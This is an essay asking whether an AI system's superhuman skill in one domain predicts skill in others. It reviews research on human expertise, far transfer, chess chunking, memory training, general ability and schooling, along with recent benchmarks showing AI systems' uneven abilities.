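# Uneven superhuman AI: what research on human expertise and transfer predicts

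## The question and the ideas it needs

People acquire skill one field at a time. A chess master has usually spent many years on the game, but that does not make them a better surgeon or judge of wine. AI systems have strong and weak fields too, but they are weak in places where a person would not be. In 2026, AI systems helped produce a computer-checked result on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous mathematical question about the equations of fluid flow. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a paper about how such systems fail on questions that most adults find easy, mentions that result at the start. One question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam coming off them. The answer is four, and models from several companies get it wrong.

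The contrast raises the question of how much we can infer about an AI system's level in one domain, B, from knowing that it far exceeds people in another domain, A. This means comparing P(superhuman in B), the chance we would give with no other information, with P(superhuman in B | superhuman in A), the chance we would give after seeing the system's results in A. If the two are nearly equal, a system could be far ahead of every living mathematician and still be poor at negotiation. If the second is close to 1, we should expect a system that is superhuman at mathematics to be superhuman at negotiation too. The answer may well differ between pairs of domains.

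In *Does Far Transfer Exist?*, Sala and Gobet (2017) pooled studies comparing chess players with other people and found that the players' overall cognitive ability was half a standard deviation higher, or about seven or eight points on an IQ scale. Stronger players also scored higher than weaker ones.

The AI systems also do well on easy questions on average. The five best models that Kelly and colleagues tested answered 96% to 98% of the 544 questions correctly on a single try, while individual human raters got 90.8% right on the 136 of those questions that they attempted. But people and models tend to make mistakes on different kinds of question. People did worst on questions about mathematics and following rules (76% correct) and best on questions about pictures (84%), whereas the models' accuracy fell from 98% on mathematics to 83% on pictures. Over 19 narrower categories, the rank correlation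 between human and model accuracy was −0.64, so models tended to do better on the kinds of question that people did worse on. The human and model figures come from different sets of questions, all of which the researchers wrote to trip up models, so only the order of the categories is comparable.

A second test shows a much wider gap on counting. In *HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 27.5% of the counting questions when given three tries at each. Three people had independently answered every one of those questions correctly. However, Su and colleagues had already removed the questions that models found easy, so the score is weak evidence of how often the model would miscount in an everyday photograph.

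### Transfer, correlation and breadth

Expertise means reliably superior performance in a domain, acquired through practice and domain knowledge. When people argue about AI, they tend to treat three different claims about expertise and ability as if they were the same.

One claim is that practice in A improves performance in B, which psychologists call transfer. Transfer is near when the two tasks are closely similar and far when they are only loosely related. Gobet and Sala (2022), in *Cognitive Training*, give studying algebra to get better at geometry as an example of near transfer, and studying algebra to get better at Chinese as an example of far transfer. Because the claim is causal, a researcher tests it by training one group in A, giving a comparison group something else to do, and then measuring both groups in B.

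Another claim is that people who are better than others at A also tend to be better at B, which is a correlation across individuals. Researchers can check this by giving many people both tests once, without training anyone.

Breadth means that a single person or system performs at a high level in every domain, or nearly every one.

An invented example shows how the correlation can hold without any transfer. Five pupils sit an algebra test and a Chinese test in September. They then take an intensive algebra course but no Chinese lessons, and sit both tests again in December.

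| Pupil | Algebra, September | Algebra, December | Chinese, September | Chinese, December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 40 | 55 | 50 | 50 |
| Ben | 50 | 65 | 45 | 45 |
| Chloe | 60 | 75 | 65 | 65 |
| Dev | 70 | 85 | 60 | 60 |
| Eva | 80 | 95 | 80 | 80 |

In September the two subjects have a very high correlation of 0.87. By December every pupil has gained 15 points in algebra and none in Chinese, so transfer is zero. The correlation is still 0.87, because adding the same amount to every algebra score doesn't change the pupils' relative positions. Something other than transfer must produce the correlation. Perhaps some pupils learn faster or have quieter homes, which helps them in both subjects. Sala and Gobet explain the chess players' advantage of half a standard deviation in the same way: people of higher ability are more likely to take up chess and to do well at it, and there is little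 evidence that the game made them cleverer.

The same table shows why a correlation among people is an unreliable guide to how broad a machine's abilities are. The straight line that best fits the pupils' September scores is Chinese = 15 + 0.75 × algebra. For a computer-algebra program that scores 100 in algebra, the line predicts 90 in Chinese, but the program cannot process Chinese and scores 0. The line was a fair summary of the pupils' scores, but it fails for the program because the program has none of whatever made the good algebra pupils good at Chinese.

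Breadth can also arise without any transfer. A pupil with enough time could take separate courses in algebra, Chinese and chess, gain nothing in one from the others, and end up good at all three. A company with enough money could similarly train an AI system on many skills separately. So evidence against far transfer is not by itself evidence that AI will stay uneven. That argument also needs a premise about what developers will train their systems to do.

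When psychologists give a large group of people many different mental tests, the scores nearly all correlate positively, a finding known as the positive manifold. The general factor, usually written *g*, summarises those correlations. Each person gets a single number, calculated from all of their scores, that accounts for as much as possible of what the tests have in common. Of the five pupils, Eva would score highest on it. The general factor describes how members of a population differ from one another, and psychologists disagree about what produces it.

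### How far apart two tasks are

Researchers have used "near" and "far" transfer to mean different things. The National Research Council's *How People Learn* (2000) describes an older usage in which near transfer runs from one school task to a very similar one and far transfer runs from school subjects to settings outside school. In that sense, a child who uses classroom arithmetic to check the change in a shop has made a far transfer. Under Gobet and Sala's definition, which depends on the subject matter, the same child has made a near transfer. Gobet and Sala accept that their distinction is qualitative and that some cases are ambiguous, though they think most are easy to classify.

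Barnett and Ceci (2002), in *When and where do we apply what we learn?*, blamed a century of inconclusive argument about far transfer on this kind of looseness. They proposed describing any case of transfer along nine dimensions. Three concern the content: whether the person learned a fixed procedure or a general principle, whether the test measures gains in speed, accuracy or choice of approach, and how much the person has to remember unprompted. The other six concern the context, and only these measure how far apart two tasks are.

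The biology-education review *Transfer* gives the example of a student who learns basic genetics in an introductory course, then goes home for winter break and talks with a relative about the chance that the relative's baby will have brown eyes.

| Dimension | In the classroom | At home | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge domain | Principles of inheritance | Inheritance of eye colour | Near |
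| Physical setting | Lecture room | Family gathering | Far |
| Time | This term | A few weeks later | Near |
| Purpose | Coursework | Curiosity about a real child | Far |
| Social setting | One person learning | One person explaining | Near |
| Format | Reading and exam questions | Conversation | Far |

The subject has barely changed, yet the student may fail to make the connection, so it would be pointless to ask whether this is near or far transfer overall. *Transfer* breaks the process into steps that help explain why the student might fail: a person has to recognise that earlier learning applies, recall it accurately, and apply it to the new case. An unfamiliar room or purpose makes recognition harder, and a long gap makes recall harder.

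The same six dimensions can describe the step from proving theorems to counting mugs. The physical and social settings hardly exist for an AI model, since both tasks reach it as a prompt. Time matters less than it does for a person, because a model does not forget once its training has finished. The purpose is similar, since both tasks ask for a correct answer. The tasks differ mainly in knowledge domain and in format, with symbols in one and an image in the other. Some failures of transfer in people come from forgetting, or from not noticing that an old lesson applies in a new place, and an AI system might avoid many of these. A failure that comes from two domains having little content in common would be harder to avoid.

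Barnett and Ceci concluded that there is substantial evidence for transfer under some conditions, that many of the important conditions remain untested, and that looking for a single figure for the size of far transfer is misguided. Gobet and Sala disagree with the last point. They think researchers should test whether different kinds of training have different effects, and they have pooled the studies to do so.

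### Jaggedness

An AI system is jagged when its pattern of strengths and weaknesses differs markedly from the human one. The definition needs this comparison because people's abilities, such as a chess master's, are uneven too. We are used to human unevenness and can plan around it. For example, an employer who hires a mathematician can assume that the new colleague is able to count cups.

Some authors use the word for something more local. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026), which traces the phrase "jagged intelligence" to the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy, applies it to strong performance combined with failures on particular inputs. The economist Joshua Gans, in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), considers a model that answers one prompt correctly and then gives a confident wrong answer to another that looks almost the same. Kelly and colleagues measured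 this directly by writing their questions in families of four close variants and asking each model every variant six times. When one of the twelve best models made any errors in a family, they were usually (in 61% to 85% of such families) all on the same variant.

Local slips of this sort affect how far one can trust a system within a domain. The inference from A to B depends on jaggedness in the wider sense, the shape of the system's whole profile of abilities. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind propose a way to map that profile. They divide cognition into ten faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, executive functions (such as planning), problem solving and social cognition. Testers would give the same tasks to the AI system and to a representative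 sample of adults who have finished secondary school, then record the percentage of people the system outperforms in each faculty. A system at the 99th percentile in reasoning and the 20th in perception would be very jagged. A system's capability floor is the level it reaches even on its weakest relevant tasks.

### What "superintelligence" already assumes

Much of the writing on advanced AI, including Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, starts from a definition in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance "in virtually all domains of interest". The definition requires breadth, so a system that solved every open problem in mathematics but could not follow a conversation would not qualify.

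It is fine to define superintelligence this way, and it then follows that a superintelligence could persuade, plan and deceive better than we can, because those skills are among the domains of interest. But the definition is not evidence that the systems companies actually build will become superintelligent in this sense. They might instead pass people by a wide margin in some domains and stay behind in others. I call the stronger outcome *uniformly superhuman*, meaning better than the best people in virtually every domain. This is a higher bar than the top profile that Burnell and colleagues describe, the 99th percentile in all ten faculties, since someone who outperforms 99% of adults can still be far short of the best surgeon or negotiator alive.

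In Bostrom's scheme, a superintelligence could also be broad without any of its parts being broad. Sotala's list of the types in Bostrom's book includes collective superintelligence, in which many smaller intellects together outperform any existing mind. Similarly, a mathematics model that passes pictures to a separate vision model may count the mugs correctly with its help. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing whole systems, including their built-in tools, for much the same reason. Whether an AI is uneven therefore depends partly on which components are counted as part of it.

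### Three views

Researchers have given broadly three answers to what skill in one domain, A, implies about skill in another, B. The first is that skill stays in its domain, because expertise consists mostly of knowledge that is useless elsewhere, such as the tens of thousands of piece patterns that a chess master recognises. If so, superhuman results in A imply little about B unless the two share content. The second is that ability is general, because performance in different domains draws on a common capacity. A system far ahead of people in A would then probably be ahead in B, or soon would be. The third is that skill depends on feedback, so what matters is whether B gives a learner quick and accurate information about its mistakes, as chess and weather forecasting do and selecting job candidates mostly does not.

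## The case that skill stays in its domain

Schools have long set exercises in close observation or careful work to improve pupils' general attention or accuracy. Thorndike and Woodworth (1901) tested whether such training works in a series of three articles, *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function*. They trained people on a narrow task and then measured their performance on similar ones.

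Thorndike and Woodworth had six people judge the areas of paper shapes by eye. They first estimated a mixed set of rectangles, triangles, circles and irregular figures, with three reference squares in view. They then practised on rectangles alone, checking the true area after each guess, and finally went through the mixed set again. By the end of practice, their average errors on the rectangles were between 0.4 and 4 square centimetres. Their average errors on the other shapes, which covered the same range of sizes, were between 5.2 and 21 square centimetres. Two of the six were worse at those shapes than before they practised.

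One person, recorded as "Be.", was an exception, and cut the average error on the other shapes from 28 to 5.2. Thorndike and Woodworth's explanation was that Be. had noticed a tendency to guess too low and had got into the habit of allowing for it, which works as well for a triangle as for a rectangle.

According to this theory, known as the theory of identical elements, practice in one task improves another only where the two share components, such as facts, habits or ways of looking. The word experiments in the third article fit the theory. Five people practised marking every printed word that contained both *e* and *s*, and took tests on other pairs of letters before and after. Their accuracy rose most on *s* with *p* and *e* with *r*, which each include a letter they had practised.

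Thorndike and Woodworth's data were noisy. One person who spent 90 minutes marking verbs became 18% faster at verbs and only 3% faster at other parts of speech, but errors on the other parts of speech fell from 15 to 4. They called their experiments rough and asked readers to trust only the general tendency.

The theory allows for transfer and indicates where to look for it. Its weakness is that Thorndike and Woodworth identified the shared element in Be.'s case after seeing the result. A researcher who names the elements afterwards can explain any outcome, so the theory needs independent evidence of what a person has learned. Later work on chess and memory supplied some of that evidence.

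### What a chess master has learned

The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot compared how chess masters and weaker players think about a move. He found that masters consider about as many possibilities as other players, perhaps fewer, but that the good moves are among them. Masters also remembered positions much better. After looking at a position for five seconds, a master could rebuild it almost perfectly.

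Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, repeated the memory test with a master, a strong amateur and a beginner. Some positions came from the middle of real games and had about 25 pieces. For others, Chase and Simon moved the pieces in real positions to random squares. The table shows the average number of pieces each player placed correctly after one five-second look. The figures for the random positions are estimates that a later review read off Chase and Simon's graph.

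| Player | Position from a game | Random position |
|---|---|---|
| Master | 16 | 2 |
| Strong amateur | 8 | 2.5 |
| Beginner | 4 | 3 |

If the master simply had a better memory, the advantage should have survived the shuffling. Chase and Simon proposed that the master sees familiar groups of pieces, which they call chunks, where the beginner sees single pieces. Similarly, a reader of English remembers "elephant" as one word rather than eight letters. Short-term memory holds about five chunks, so a master who recalls 20 or more pieces must be fitting four or five into each.

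Chase and Simon looked for the boundaries between these chunks by videotaping the players and timing each piece they placed. In a separate task, the players copied a position that stayed in view and could look at it as often as they liked. Pieces placed after a single glance usually followed one another within two seconds, but the gap was longer when the player looked again. Chase and Simon therefore treated a pause of more than two seconds in the memory task as the start of a new chunk. They proposed that short-term memory holds only a label for each chunk, which gives access to the full pattern in long-term memory.

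The master recognised four of nine further positions as coming from games he knew, but he recalled these only slightly better than the others (83% of pieces correct, against 79%). Small patterns that recur across thousands of games were enough for him to recall most of a position without knowing the game.

Stronger chess players recall random positions slightly better than weaker players do, although textbooks reported for two decades that the expert's advantage disappears completely on random material. *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill* (Gobet and Simon, 1996) collected 13 experiments, and in 12 of them the strongest group remembered more of the random positions than the weakest group did. The exception was Chase and Simon's experiment. A player rated 400 Elo points above another, who can expect to score about ten points out of eleven against them,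 recalls roughly five more pieces from a game position but only one more from a random one.

Gobet and Simon argue that the chunk explanation predicts this. A random board contains a few familiar patterns by chance, and someone who knows more patterns will spot more of them. Their computer model also recalled more of the random boards as it learned more chunks from game positions. The effect extends beyond chess. *Memory for the Meaningless*, a meta-analysis that covers board games, programming, sports and music, reports a correlation of 0.42 between expertise and recall of scrambled material from the expert's own field.

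Sala and Gobet found that chess players score half a standard deviation above other people on general mental tests, although earlier reviews cited by Gobet and Simon had found no advantage. This modest lead is a poor explanation for a fourfold difference in recall that nearly vanishes when the pieces are shuffled. Most of the master's advantage over the beginner in this test comes from knowing how chess pieces are usually arranged, which is of little use away from a chessboard.

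### Eighty digits and six consonants

Psychologists study chess masters who are already experts, so it is hard to tell how much of their skill came from practice and how much they started with. William Chase and Anders Ericsson avoided this problem by training an expert from scratch. They paid an undergraduate known as SF, who had average memory and intelligence for a student, to practise a single task for about an hour a day, several days a week. An experimenter read out random digits at one per second, and SF repeated them in order. The next list was one digit longer if he was correct and one digit shorter if he made a mistake.

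*Acquisition of a Memory Skill* (Ericsson, Chase and Faloon, 1980) reports that one participant, SF, could at first recall about seven digits, as most people can, and reached 79 after more than 230 hours of practice.

SF described his thoughts after each trial, so the researchers could follow his method. For four days he repeated the digits to himself, as nearly everyone does, and on the fourth he said he had reached his limit. His span jumped on the fifth day, when he started to hear the digits as running times. He was a good long-distance runner. *Skilled Memory* (Chase and Ericsson, 1980) gives the example of 3492, which he coded as 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, close to the world record for the mile. Later he added people's ages for groups that could not be times, so that 896 became a very old man of 89.6. After six months he was coding 95% of the digits as times or ages.

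Chase and Ericsson then tested whether SF's digit span depended on the codes. When they gave him lists that could not be split into running times, his average span fell from 15.9 to 12.7. It might have fallen further if he had not found workarounds, such as treating 564 as 6 minutes 4 seconds and remembering the conversion. With lists made entirely of possible running times, his span rose from 15.3 to 19.5.

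A person who can hold seven items, and who uses a code to pack four digits into each, stops at 28 digits. To reach 79, SF also learned to arrange his groups in a hierarchy, with a fixed plan for how many groups of four and of three would come in each part of the list. Chase and Ericsson (1979), in *A Mnemonic System for Digit Span*, compared him with a woman who invented an equally elaborate code from dates and times of day but never planned her groups in advance. She levelled off at about 18 digits. They also taught SF's whole system to another long-distance runner, who after about 75 hours was ahead of where SF had been after the same amount of practice.

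After three months, the researchers switched SF from digits to consonants for one session, and his span was about six. He had built a large store of links between digits and races, such as times for the mile, but these didn't apply to consonants. The hierarchy might have helped somewhat with letters, but he had no letter codes to put in it. Chase and Ericsson concluded that practice had not enlarged his short-term memory, and that its reliable capacity was still three or four units.

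These results come from one student, who took the letter test when his digit span was still far below 79. The case is still strong evidence about the mechanism because the two tasks are so similar. Both involve repeating a list of arbitrary symbols in order. An observer who saw only the digit results would have said that SF had an extraordinary memory, but his memory for letters was not extraordinary.

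### What happens when researchers train people

Other kinds of practice might do better than SF's. Chess, music and exercises for working memory (holding items in mind while using or updating them) all seem to demand concentration and reasoning, so perhaps they strengthen those abilities in general. Sala and Gobet pooled the experiments that had tested this in typically developing children and young adolescents. They chose this age group because they expected abilities that are still developing to be the easiest to improve.

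The next table gives the trained children's gains over the comparison children, in standard deviations, on tests of general ability and school subjects. An effect of 0.34 would move a child from the 50th percentile to about the 63rd.

| Training | All studies | Against passive controls | Against active controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 0.34 | not given separately | 0.10 (one study) |
| Music | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
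| Working memory | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.05 |

Children in a passive control group carry on as usual, while those in an active control group do something else new and engaging for as long as the trained children have their lessons. The difference matters because a chess course also brings novelty, perhaps an enthusiastic teacher, and a general expectation that everyone will do better, any of which might raise test scores for a while. Researchers who compare the trained children with a passive group count any such gains as an effect of chess. Thorndike and Woodworth met a simpler version of the problem in 1901, when eight people with no training took three of the word tests twice and were 5% to 14% faster the second time.

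In the music studies, the effect falls from 0.25 to 0.03 between the two kinds of comparison. Taken at face value, this means any interesting activity would have produced about nine tenths of the apparent benefit. That estimate is rough because the two figures come from different sets of comparisons.

The evidence for near transfer was much stronger. Children who trained their working memory improved on other memory tasks by 0.46 standard deviations compared with passive controls and 0.44 with active ones. So the training worked and the tests could detect it, but the gains were limited to tasks similar to those the children had practised.

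*Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training* (Sala, Aksayli and colleagues, 2019) pooled the results of earlier meta-analyses. The data covered 21,968 participants, including children with learning disabilities, adults and older people, and the training included video games and games that involve physical exercise. Each included study had a control group, tests before and after training, and participants who had not chosen their own group.

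Sala and colleagues also had to deal with small experiments, typically with about 20 people in each group. With groups that size, researchers have a good chance of detecting a true effect only if it is at least around 0.8 or 0.9 of a standard deviation. Detecting an effect of 0.3 would take about 175 people per group. Small studies that report a success have therefore usually overestimated it, and journals prefer to publish successes. One way to correct for this is to plot each study's effect against its margin of error, fit a line, and read off the predicted effect at zero error.

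With that kind of correction, and with active control groups only, working-memory training still improved performance on other memory tasks by 0.19 of a standard deviation. The average effect on far transfer was zero. Once Sala and colleagues had allowed for chance, that effect also did not vary between programmes or populations, so they found no sign that the average was hiding some programmes that work and others that do harm. They call the lack of generalisation "an invariant of human cognition".

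That conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports. Most of these studies tested short courses, and no experiment has randomly assigned people to play chess for ten years. The studies also measured test scores immediately after training. Thorndike and Woodworth had noted that practice in one task might help a person learn a second task faster without making them better at it initially, and such scores would miss that effect. The pooled studies do show that a moderate amount of practice at a demanding activity does not produce a general improvement large enough to measure.

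Some people excel in several fields. Sala and colleagues attribute this to higher general ability rather than transfer, because higher ability lets a person learn each field faster.

### The dispute over music

Critics have disputed the evidence on music most strongly. In 2020, Sala and Gobet published a larger analysis of music lessons, covering 54 studies and 6,984 children. The overall effect was 0.18, but it was 0.06 in the studies with active control groups. Bigand and Tillmann used the same data and program in *Near and far transfer* (2021) and reached a different conclusion.

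Their main objection is that some active control groups were trained in the skill being tested. In some studies the comparison children had lessons in phonological skills, such as hearing the separate sounds in a word, and then both groups took a test of phonological skills. The test measured near transfer for the comparison group but far transfer for the musicians. If the two groups score the same, music lessons have improved a child's grasp of speech sounds as much as direct teaching did, which should not count as a null result. Bigand and Tillmann found 21 such comparisons among the 254 in the data, 18 of them about phonology. Sala and Gobet had been careful to remove musical tests, on which the musicians would have had the same unfair advantage.

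Bigand and Tillmann also questioned a finding that the benefit vanished when researchers assigned children to groups at random. Sala and Gobet got this result only after removing five unusually influential results, although their program had flagged nine, and testing three possible explanatory factors one at a time. When the factors were tested together, as in the rest of the paper, the effect of random assignment was no longer statistically significant.

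The reanalysis gave an effect of 0.234 standard deviations, enough to move an average child to about the 59th percentile. Bigand and Tillmann conclude that music "may be special" in producing small far-transfer effects, but they accept that far transfer is rare elsewhere.

The objection about unequal controls is a good one, and it shows that an active control does not guarantee a fair test. An active control removes the effect of novelty, but it can also subtract a real benefit if the alternative activity teaches what the test measures. The figure of 0.234 also deserves some caution, because Bigand and Tillmann decided which comparisons to drop when the results were already public. They warn in the same article about analysts who make such decisions after the event.

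Defenders of identical elements can also reply that music lessons train people to listen closely to sound, so on language tests, some gain in hearing speech sounds might count as fairly near transfer. Bigand and Tillmann answer that phonological tests require more than listening. A child may have to detect a rhyme, or remove one sound from a made-up word to leave a real one, and nothing in a music lesson resembles that. The disagreement is partly about where near transfer ends, which Barnett and Ceci's dimensions were meant to settle. Even on Bigand and Tillmann's figure, though, violin lessons improve a child's other skills very little compared with their violin playing.

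### From people to AI systems

People who argue that AI will be uneven take these findings as a guide to skill in general. AI systems also become skilled by training on examples, and what they learn may be as specific as a chess master's chunks or SF's running times.

*The Limits of Intelligence and Me*, a 2013 post on the discussion forum LessWrong, gives an early, informal version of this argument. Its author had been the cleverest child in every class and expected to win at anything mental. Near the end of high school, he tried the strategy game StarCraft online and lost almost every match. The other players had played far more. He had also made false assumptions about the game's design, which he could have corrected by testing them or perhaps by reading a guide. He concluded that "when untrained brilliance goes up against domain expertise, domain expertise will generally win".

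He was mainly warning clever people not to dismiss experts in other fields. The post criticizes a remark by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, that he ought to be able to handle almost anything on the fly. It also quotes Robin Hanson, an economist who had earlier worked in physics, philosophy and AI, and who said that in his experience, experts in most academic fields know a lot that outsiders fail to notice. The post is anecdotal evidence, but it fits the experiments well. SF before his fifth day of practice and the beginner in Chase and Simon's chess study weren't stupid, but they hadn't learned the patterns.

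Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and later of Safe Superintelligence, applied a similar idea to AI models in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He was trying to explain why models that scored well on difficult tests still made elementary mistakes in everyday programming. He compared two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, works through every problem there is, and becomes one of the best. The other practises for perhaps 100 hours and also does very well. Sutskever expects the second student to have the better career, and thinks the models are like the first student, but more extreme.

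An example with invented numbers shows why the comparison is persuasive. Suppose a contest score is general aptitude plus the gain from practice. One student practises for 10,000 hours, which adds 60 points, and another practises for 100 hours, which adds 20. If both score 90, the first has an aptitude of 30 and the second 70. The second student should therefore do much better on a new kind of task that neither has practised.

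By the same reasoning, a superhuman result in domain A is weaker evidence about ability in domain B the more the system was trained specifically for A. If a company has trained a system on millions of mathematical problems, that training mostly explains its success at mathematics, and there is less need to suppose it has a broad ability. The same success from a system that had seen little mathematics would be a much better reason to expect success elsewhere.

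Sutskever's comparison and the research on transfer both lead to the prediction of uneven AI, but from different premises. Sala and colleagues hold that practised skill fails to generalise in people, whereas Sutskever holds that people generalise well and that the models of 2025 did so much worse. If Sutskever is right, a better training method could remove the unevenness, because people already show that better generalisation is possible. If the unevenness follows from the nature of skill itself, no training method would remove it, and the only remedy would be to train the system in each domain separately.

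That remedy is far easier for a machine than for a person. Gobet and Simon cite an estimate that a high level of expertise takes about 10,000 hours, or ten years, of intense practice and study, so few people have time to reach it in more than one or two fields. SF would have had to start again with a new set of codes to memorize consonants as well as he memorized digits. A company can train one model on both and then copy it as often as it likes. A language model has also been trained on much of what people have written, including the guides that the StarCraft player never opened. It is rarely a complete novice in a field, so the comparison with humans is imperfect. The view therefore predicts weakness mainly in domains where the relevant patterns are not written down and where developers have not trained, or cannot train, the system.

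The 2013 post also limits its claim to differences in intelligence between humans, which it suggests might be tiny compared with the gap between Einstein and a possible superintelligence. It allows that a superintelligence could perhaps beat any human expert at anything without first acquiring expertise in the field.

How much that exception covers depends on what the expert knows. The patterns in a chess master's memory all follow from the rules of the game, so a powerful enough reasoner could in principle work out good moves from the rules alone. SF's running times were one convenient code among many, and a quick thinker could invent another. But StarCraft's designers chose the costs and strengths of its units, and nobody can know them without playing the game or reading about it. The same is true of what a particular person is willing to accept in a negotiation. A superintelligence might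 need far fewer observations than a person to learn such things, but it would still need some.

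## The case that ability is general

Sala and colleagues attribute success in several fields to general ability, a concession that people who expect AI to become superhuman in every field can use to support their view. A system that learns much faster than people might overtake them in one field after another, even if skill in one never transfers to the next.

Four arguments support this view. People's scores on different mental tests correlate, long schooling raises those scores, humans have mastered things they never evolved to do, and a machine could practise everything. The last argument could hold even if the other three fail, because it doesn't require ability to be general.

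### Correlations among people

The psychologist Charles Spearman reported the positive manifold in 1904 and proposed a single "general intelligence" to explain it. The general factor typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variation in people's scores, according to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026). The choice of tests makes little difference to this factor. When researchers put together separate sets of tests, meant to measure different abilities, the general factors from those sets correlated above 0.95.

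Ritchie, Bates and Deary (2015), in *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability*, analysed ten tests of reasoning, memory, speed and other skills taken by 1,091 Scots at about age 70. Every pair of tests correlated positively, from 0.16 to 0.62, and one factor accounted for about 43% of the variation in scores. Most of the participants had also taken an intelligence test at school in 1947, when they were 11. Their scores on that test accounted for about half of the variation in the general factor nearly 60 years later.

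General ability also predicts how well people learn at school. *Does Students’ Level of Intelligence Moderate the Relationship* reviews research in which general ability correlates between 0.61 and 0.77 with standardised test scores and about 0.44 with school grades. *The Role of Need for Cognition and Its Interaction with Fluid Intelligence* cites a meta-analysis that found a correlation of 0.54 with grades.

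The link between general cognitive ability and performance at work is weaker, and psychologists disagree about how much weaker. The best-known estimate of the correlation is 0.51, from a 1998 review by Frank Schmidt and John Hunter. Paul Sackett and colleagues revised it to 0.31 in 2022. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability and Job Performance* (2023), which uses data from this century, puts it at 0.22.

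Much of the dispute concerns a statistical correction. If an employer hires only applicants with high scores, the employees' scores will vary less than the applicants' did, which hides part of the correlation between scores and job performance. For example, a correlation of 0.20 among employees corresponds to about 0.29 among applicants whose scores are spread 1.5 times as widely. But a reviewer often can't find out how widely the applicants' scores were spread. Sackett's group argues in *Correcting for range restriction in meta-analysis* that the spread is often similar among applicants and employees, so leaving out the correction causes only a modest underestimate. Ones and Viswesvaran defend the correction in *A response to speculations about concurrent validities in selection*, and they were among the psychologists who continued the argument in *In defence of cognitive ability testing*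 (2025).

The prediction depends a good deal on which correlation we use. About one person in 740 is at least three standard deviations above average in general ability. With a correlation of 0.51, our best guess is that someone at the three-standard-deviation mark will do their job better than 94% of people would. With a correlation of 0.22, that falls to 75%.

Johnson (2018), in *A Tempest in A Ladle*, argues that general measures are best for predicting general, long-term outcomes, while a specific measure closely related to the outcome is better for predicting a specific, immediate one. By this reasoning, a superhuman result in mathematics, which is a specific measure, should be a good predictor of the system's next piece of mathematics and a much weaker predictor of its overall competence.

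Sotala cites evidence that differences in ability still matter at the top of the human range, from a long-running American study of exceptionally talented young people. If ability stopped mattering above some threshold, being far above the human range would bring little extra benefit. Within the top 1%, 32% of the highest quarter earned a doctorate, compared with 20% of the lowest quarter, and 7.5% earned a patent, compared with 3.8%. In a still more selective group, about one person in 10,000, 19% had patents. These are correlations, and the most talented children may also have had better schools or more ambition, but they show no sign of such a threshold.

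This evidence describes differences between people, who have similar brains and mostly similar childhoods. Psychologists have also proposed explanations of the positive manifold that involve no single underlying ability. The human data therefore support the fairly narrow claim that someone who learns one thing unusually fast will probably learn other things faster than average too. Data on AI models are needed to tell whether they resemble people in this respect.

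### Years of schooling

Most training studies that found no far transfer tested short courses. School lasts for years and covers many subjects, so it is a better test of what long, broad training can do. But cleverer children tend to stay in education longer, which would produce a correlation between schooling and intelligence even if schooling had no effect.

In *How much does education improve intelligence?*, Ritchie and Tucker-Drob (2018) pooled 142 results from 42 datasets covering 615,812 people. They included only studies that used one of three methods to separate the effect of schooling from the effect of selection.

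| What the researchers compared | Gain per extra year (IQ points) | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| People with similar early test scores who spent different lengths of time in education | 1.2 | The early test measures ability imperfectly |
| People affected and unaffected by a law that lengthened compulsory schooling | 2.1 | The result applies mainly to people who would otherwise have left early |
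| Children born on either side of the cut-off date for starting school | 5.2 | Ritchie and Tucker-Drob found no study of whether the gain lasts into adulthood |

A Norwegian school reform is an example of the second method. In the 1960s the government raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine, but municipalities made the change at different times, so a young man's schooling depended partly on where he lived. The army tested nearly all young men when they reported for military service, and researchers used those scores to estimate a gain of 3.7 IQ points for each extra year of school.

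Across the studies of such reforms, the gain was about as large at around age 70 as at 18. The studies of starting dates found a gain of 6.2 points on tests of school subjects and 3.8 on other tests. The 3.8-point gain is more relevant here because those tests mostly measured abilities such as reasoning and speed, which schools don't teach directly.

The lowest figure in the table may still be too high. Suppose two children both score 110 at age ten, one with a true score of 105 who was lucky on the day and one with a true score of 115 who was unlucky. The second child is more likely to go to university and will probably score higher as an adult whether or not university makes any difference. A researcher who treats the two as equally able at ten will attribute the gap to university. Eriksson, Sorjonen and colleagues (2024), in *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows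 attenuated effect*, corrected for this problem, and for the crudeness of the adult test, in data on British people born in 1970. They estimated a gain of 0.4 IQ points per year of higher education. The other two methods don't depend on an early test, so this criticism doesn't apply to them.

A gain of 2.1 points is about 0.14 of a standard deviation, which is small for a year of full-time study. We can't multiply it by twelve to get the effect of a whole education, because Ritchie and Tucker-Drob knew of no rigorous study of whether the gains add up from year to year. Still, the effect is real, and it is on abilities that short courses have failed to improve.

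If schooling raises the general factor, it should raise scores on every test that depends on that factor. If it teaches separate skills, it will raise only some scores. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob couldn't tell which happens, because most of their studies reported individual tests. Ritchie and colleagues had addressed the question with the Scottish data by adjusting for scores at age 11 and comparing three models. In these models, schooling raises only the general factor, both the factor and some particular skills, or only particular skills. The model with only particular skills fitted best.

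In that model, schooling was linked to seven of the ten tests. The other three require people to hold a short sequence in mind, such as a list of digits to repeat backwards. Similarly, SF's months of practice with digits did not improve his memory for letters. The schooling result also fits Spearman's view that education had a large influence on specific abilities but "little if any" on the general one.

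These results come from one group of people, all born in 1936, whose length of schooling was not randomly assigned. The models in which schooling raised the general factor also fitted the data well, though less well. Results in children are somewhat different. *Schooling substantially improves intelligence* (2022), a study of 6,567 children aged nine to eleven, found that schooling raised working memory as well as knowledge and reasoning. Some gains may fade over the following 60 years, or the two sets of tests may have measured different things.

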